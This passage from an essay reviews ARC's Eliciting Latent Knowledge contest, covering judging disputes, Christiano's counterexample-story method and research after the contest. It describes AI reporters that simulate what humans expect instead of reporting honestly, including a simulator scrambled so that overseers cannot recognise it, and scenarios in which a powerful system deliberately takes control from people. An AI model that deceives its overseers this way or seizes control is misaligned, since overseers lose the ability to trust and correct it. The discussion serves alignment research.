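One entrant argued online that no known counterexample applied to one of their proposals. A judge replied that it belonged to the family of proposals that fail because of hidden information. After a long exchange, the judge realised they had been looking at a different entry by the same person. The judge then agreed that the proposal was more promising than those that hidden information defeats. They sketched a new counterexample, similar to the one about the shortcut reporter, but hadn't yet worked it out precisely. The judging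 had been careless, but the entrant could identify a specific error and get an answer, whereas someone who lost the alignment prize could mostly just disagree with the judges' taste.

In response to the general worry, Christiano said that one can test a story by adding detail. He had once argued against a method that searches for models of the world that people can understand. His story had an AI system simulating the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail, but he found that a less detailed simulation caused the same difficulty for the method. He pointed out that cryptographers had also begun with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and had only gradually arrived at exact definitions. He conceded that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a mathematical object.

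This is a good defence of the rejections, because most of the proposals failed in cases where the right answer was clear. It gives less reason to trust a proposal that survives. Suppose 1% of proposals work, and the breaker finds a counterexample to 95% of those that don't. The chance that a surviving proposal works is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety, but hoped for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the method, alongside a great deal of practical testing.

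### Useful ideas that fail in the worst case

A breaker rejects a method that fails in one conceivable case out of a hundred just as firmly as one that always fails. This might be too strict. For example, one strategy was to look for signs of human simulation, and ARC's counterexample was a human simulator so scrambled that nobody could recognise what it was doing. An entrant objected that the known ways of making even a tiny program unreadable take impractical amounts of computing power.

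The judge answered that scrambling multiplies the computation needed to simulate a person by only a fixed factor, while honest translation could need arbitrarily more computation than simulation. If scrambling makes a simulator use 1,000 times as much computation, but translation needs 10,000 times as much as plain simulation, the scrambled simulator still needs only a tenth as much as the translator. The judge also thought much simpler scrambling would probably be enough. The entrant accepted the counterexample under the contest's rules but still expected the strategy to work in practice. Both positions are reasonable, and only experience with real models could show whether the gap between simulation and translation is ever that large.

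Another reader thought ARC was excluding the most promising solutions. Training data alone never determine what a model learns, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. Christiano's method partly allows for this. If every known approach fails, he may add an assumption about the world that seems true and discard the stories that violate it. But after the contest, Xu wrote that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original couldn't be solved.

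Christiano and his co-authors expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had rejected, and ARC told entrants that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and that only empirical work would matter. A newcomer whose idea would work on most real systems would therefore have learned more from an experiment than from ARC's verdict.

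### The bet on the problem

Counterexamples also can't show that ELK is worth solving. Dewey doubted that developers would use MIRI's theories, and someone could have the same doubt about a method designed for the worst case. Optimists about alignment might expect honest reporting to be easy in practice, or hope that people will need to supervise only weaker systems, which could then help with the rest.

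Christiano and his co-authors replied that a solution might help people give powerful AI systems goals that are safe to pursue. They argued that even without a solution, developers would learn from the failures what to measure and when to distrust other methods. They said they could trace every counterexample to a situation in which a powerful system deliberately takes control from people. That makes the link to safety clearer than it was for most of MIRI's theorems, but it doesn't show that such a situation is likely.

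Most of the judges' ELK report, and the contest, concerned the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The judges also didn't know whether this mismatch was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, so a complete solution to it could be worth ten times as much in one case as in the other.

### ELK after the contest

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Soon after the contest, Xu thought there was about a one in three chance of solving the entire problem. Nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick, but he didn't think the work had revealed a fundamental obstacle.

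The Alignment Research Center then turned to the more mathematical problem of formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption of independence is the habit of treating two facts as unrelated until one finds a connection. For example, someone who thinks each of two distant digits of pi has a 10% chance of being 7 would put the chance that both are 7 at 1%, and revise this if they discovered a pattern. The problem is close to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty.

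EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls ELK a core difficulty in alignment and describes a project to find out what deep learning models know. The forum index *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists later proposals and criticisms, including David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* from May 2025. Matolcsi wrote about low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to find by random testing. Researchers can check such estimates on small models by running the models enough times, so this part of the agenda can get empirical feedback that the contest entries never had. The original worst-case problem still appears to be unsolved in 2026.
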